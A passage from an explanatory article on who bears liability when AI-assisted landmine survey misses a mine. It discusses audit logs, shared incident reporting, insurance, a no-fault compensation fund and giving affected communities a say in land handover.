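Gasser wants mine action to consider liability alongside the technical questions about AI. Some possible remedies would also produce better evidence about misses.

**Audit logs** would let investigators reconstruct the survey of the farmer's field. The logs would need to include the original images, the software version, the alarm threshold, the objects reported and the analyst's decisions. Storage is cheap, since a million photographs of ten megabytes each fit on a ten-terabyte hard drive. Keeping the records long enough is harder. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from high-risk systems, so the logs could be gone by the time a mine explodes three years later. The national authority could receive a copy on the day of the survey and keep it for as long as people use the land, so that the records survive if the operator goes bankrupt or deletes its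 own copy to avoid blame.

Victims also need access to the records. GICHD's checklist for national authorities covers whether an injured person or a relative can obtain the investigation report, and whether the authority may redact or withhold it. Access also helps a careful operator, because the stored images may show that grass hid the mine completely.

Shared incident reports could reveal faults that no single operator would notice. If eight operators each miss one mine of the same type in tall grass, each may blame bad luck. A common database that records the software version, mine type and ground would show the pattern. But operators have reasons not to report. Afghanistan's mine action centre lowered an operator's performance score after a missed mine, which could reduce its chance of funding, and Croatia's Interior Ministry can fine a clearance company, according to UNMAS. An authority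 could encourage reporting by punishing concealment more heavily than a reported miss. It would also have to compare misses per area of land surveyed, or the most active operators would look the worst.

Insurance could reward good validation, because an insurer could charge less for a detector with a low and well-measured miss rate. Without such measurements, the insurer has to guess the risk and will charge more. With AI, unlike with separate human teams, one faulty update could miss the same mine type in 500 fields, and the linked claims could bankrupt a small insurer just when victims need it. A policy is useful to the farmer only if it continues after handover and pays without proof of negligence. Few operators are likely to buy such cover unless authorities or donors require and fund it.

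**A compensation fund** would solve the farmer's problem most directly. It would pay her once investigators confirmed that a mine on released land had injured her, without requiring her to prove fault. Suppose missed ordnance on the 98.39 km² that Ukraine cancelled in 2025 eventually injured five people (an invented number) and the fund paid each of them $100,000. The fund would need about $51 for every hectare cancelled. If the authority charged an amount like this to each survey, the price of releasing land would include some of the harm from misses.

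A fund could also make operators careless if it always paid in their place. Croatia's model reduces this danger because the state compensates the victim and then reclaims the money from any operator found responsible. EU law would allow a similar claim against a software supplier, since someone who takes over a victim's rights can sue in the victim's place. EU law also permits national schemes to compensate victims of defective products when nobody liable can pay, though preferably not with public money. The poorest mined countries would probably need donors to finance their funds. At the UN meeting in April 2026, Save the Children said that only 5% of mine action funding went to victim assistance.

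**Affected communities should have a say** because they bear the risk both of using released land and of waiting for it. At the same meeting, Libya's mine action centre raised concerns about including AI in national standards while remaining accountable to communities. GICHD's checklist covers whether authorities consult local people when they define "all reasonable effort" for an area. In GICHD's model of handover, local authorities and landowners sign the certificate. Before signing, they should know whether anyone searched the ground, which mines the survey could not detect, how often the software misses the mines it could detect, and who pays after an accident.

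Consultation can also become a way to shift blame. A family with no other land may agree to an early release because the alternative is hunger, and an official could later argue that they accepted the danger. The handover certificate should therefore state that signing it does not waive any right to compensation.
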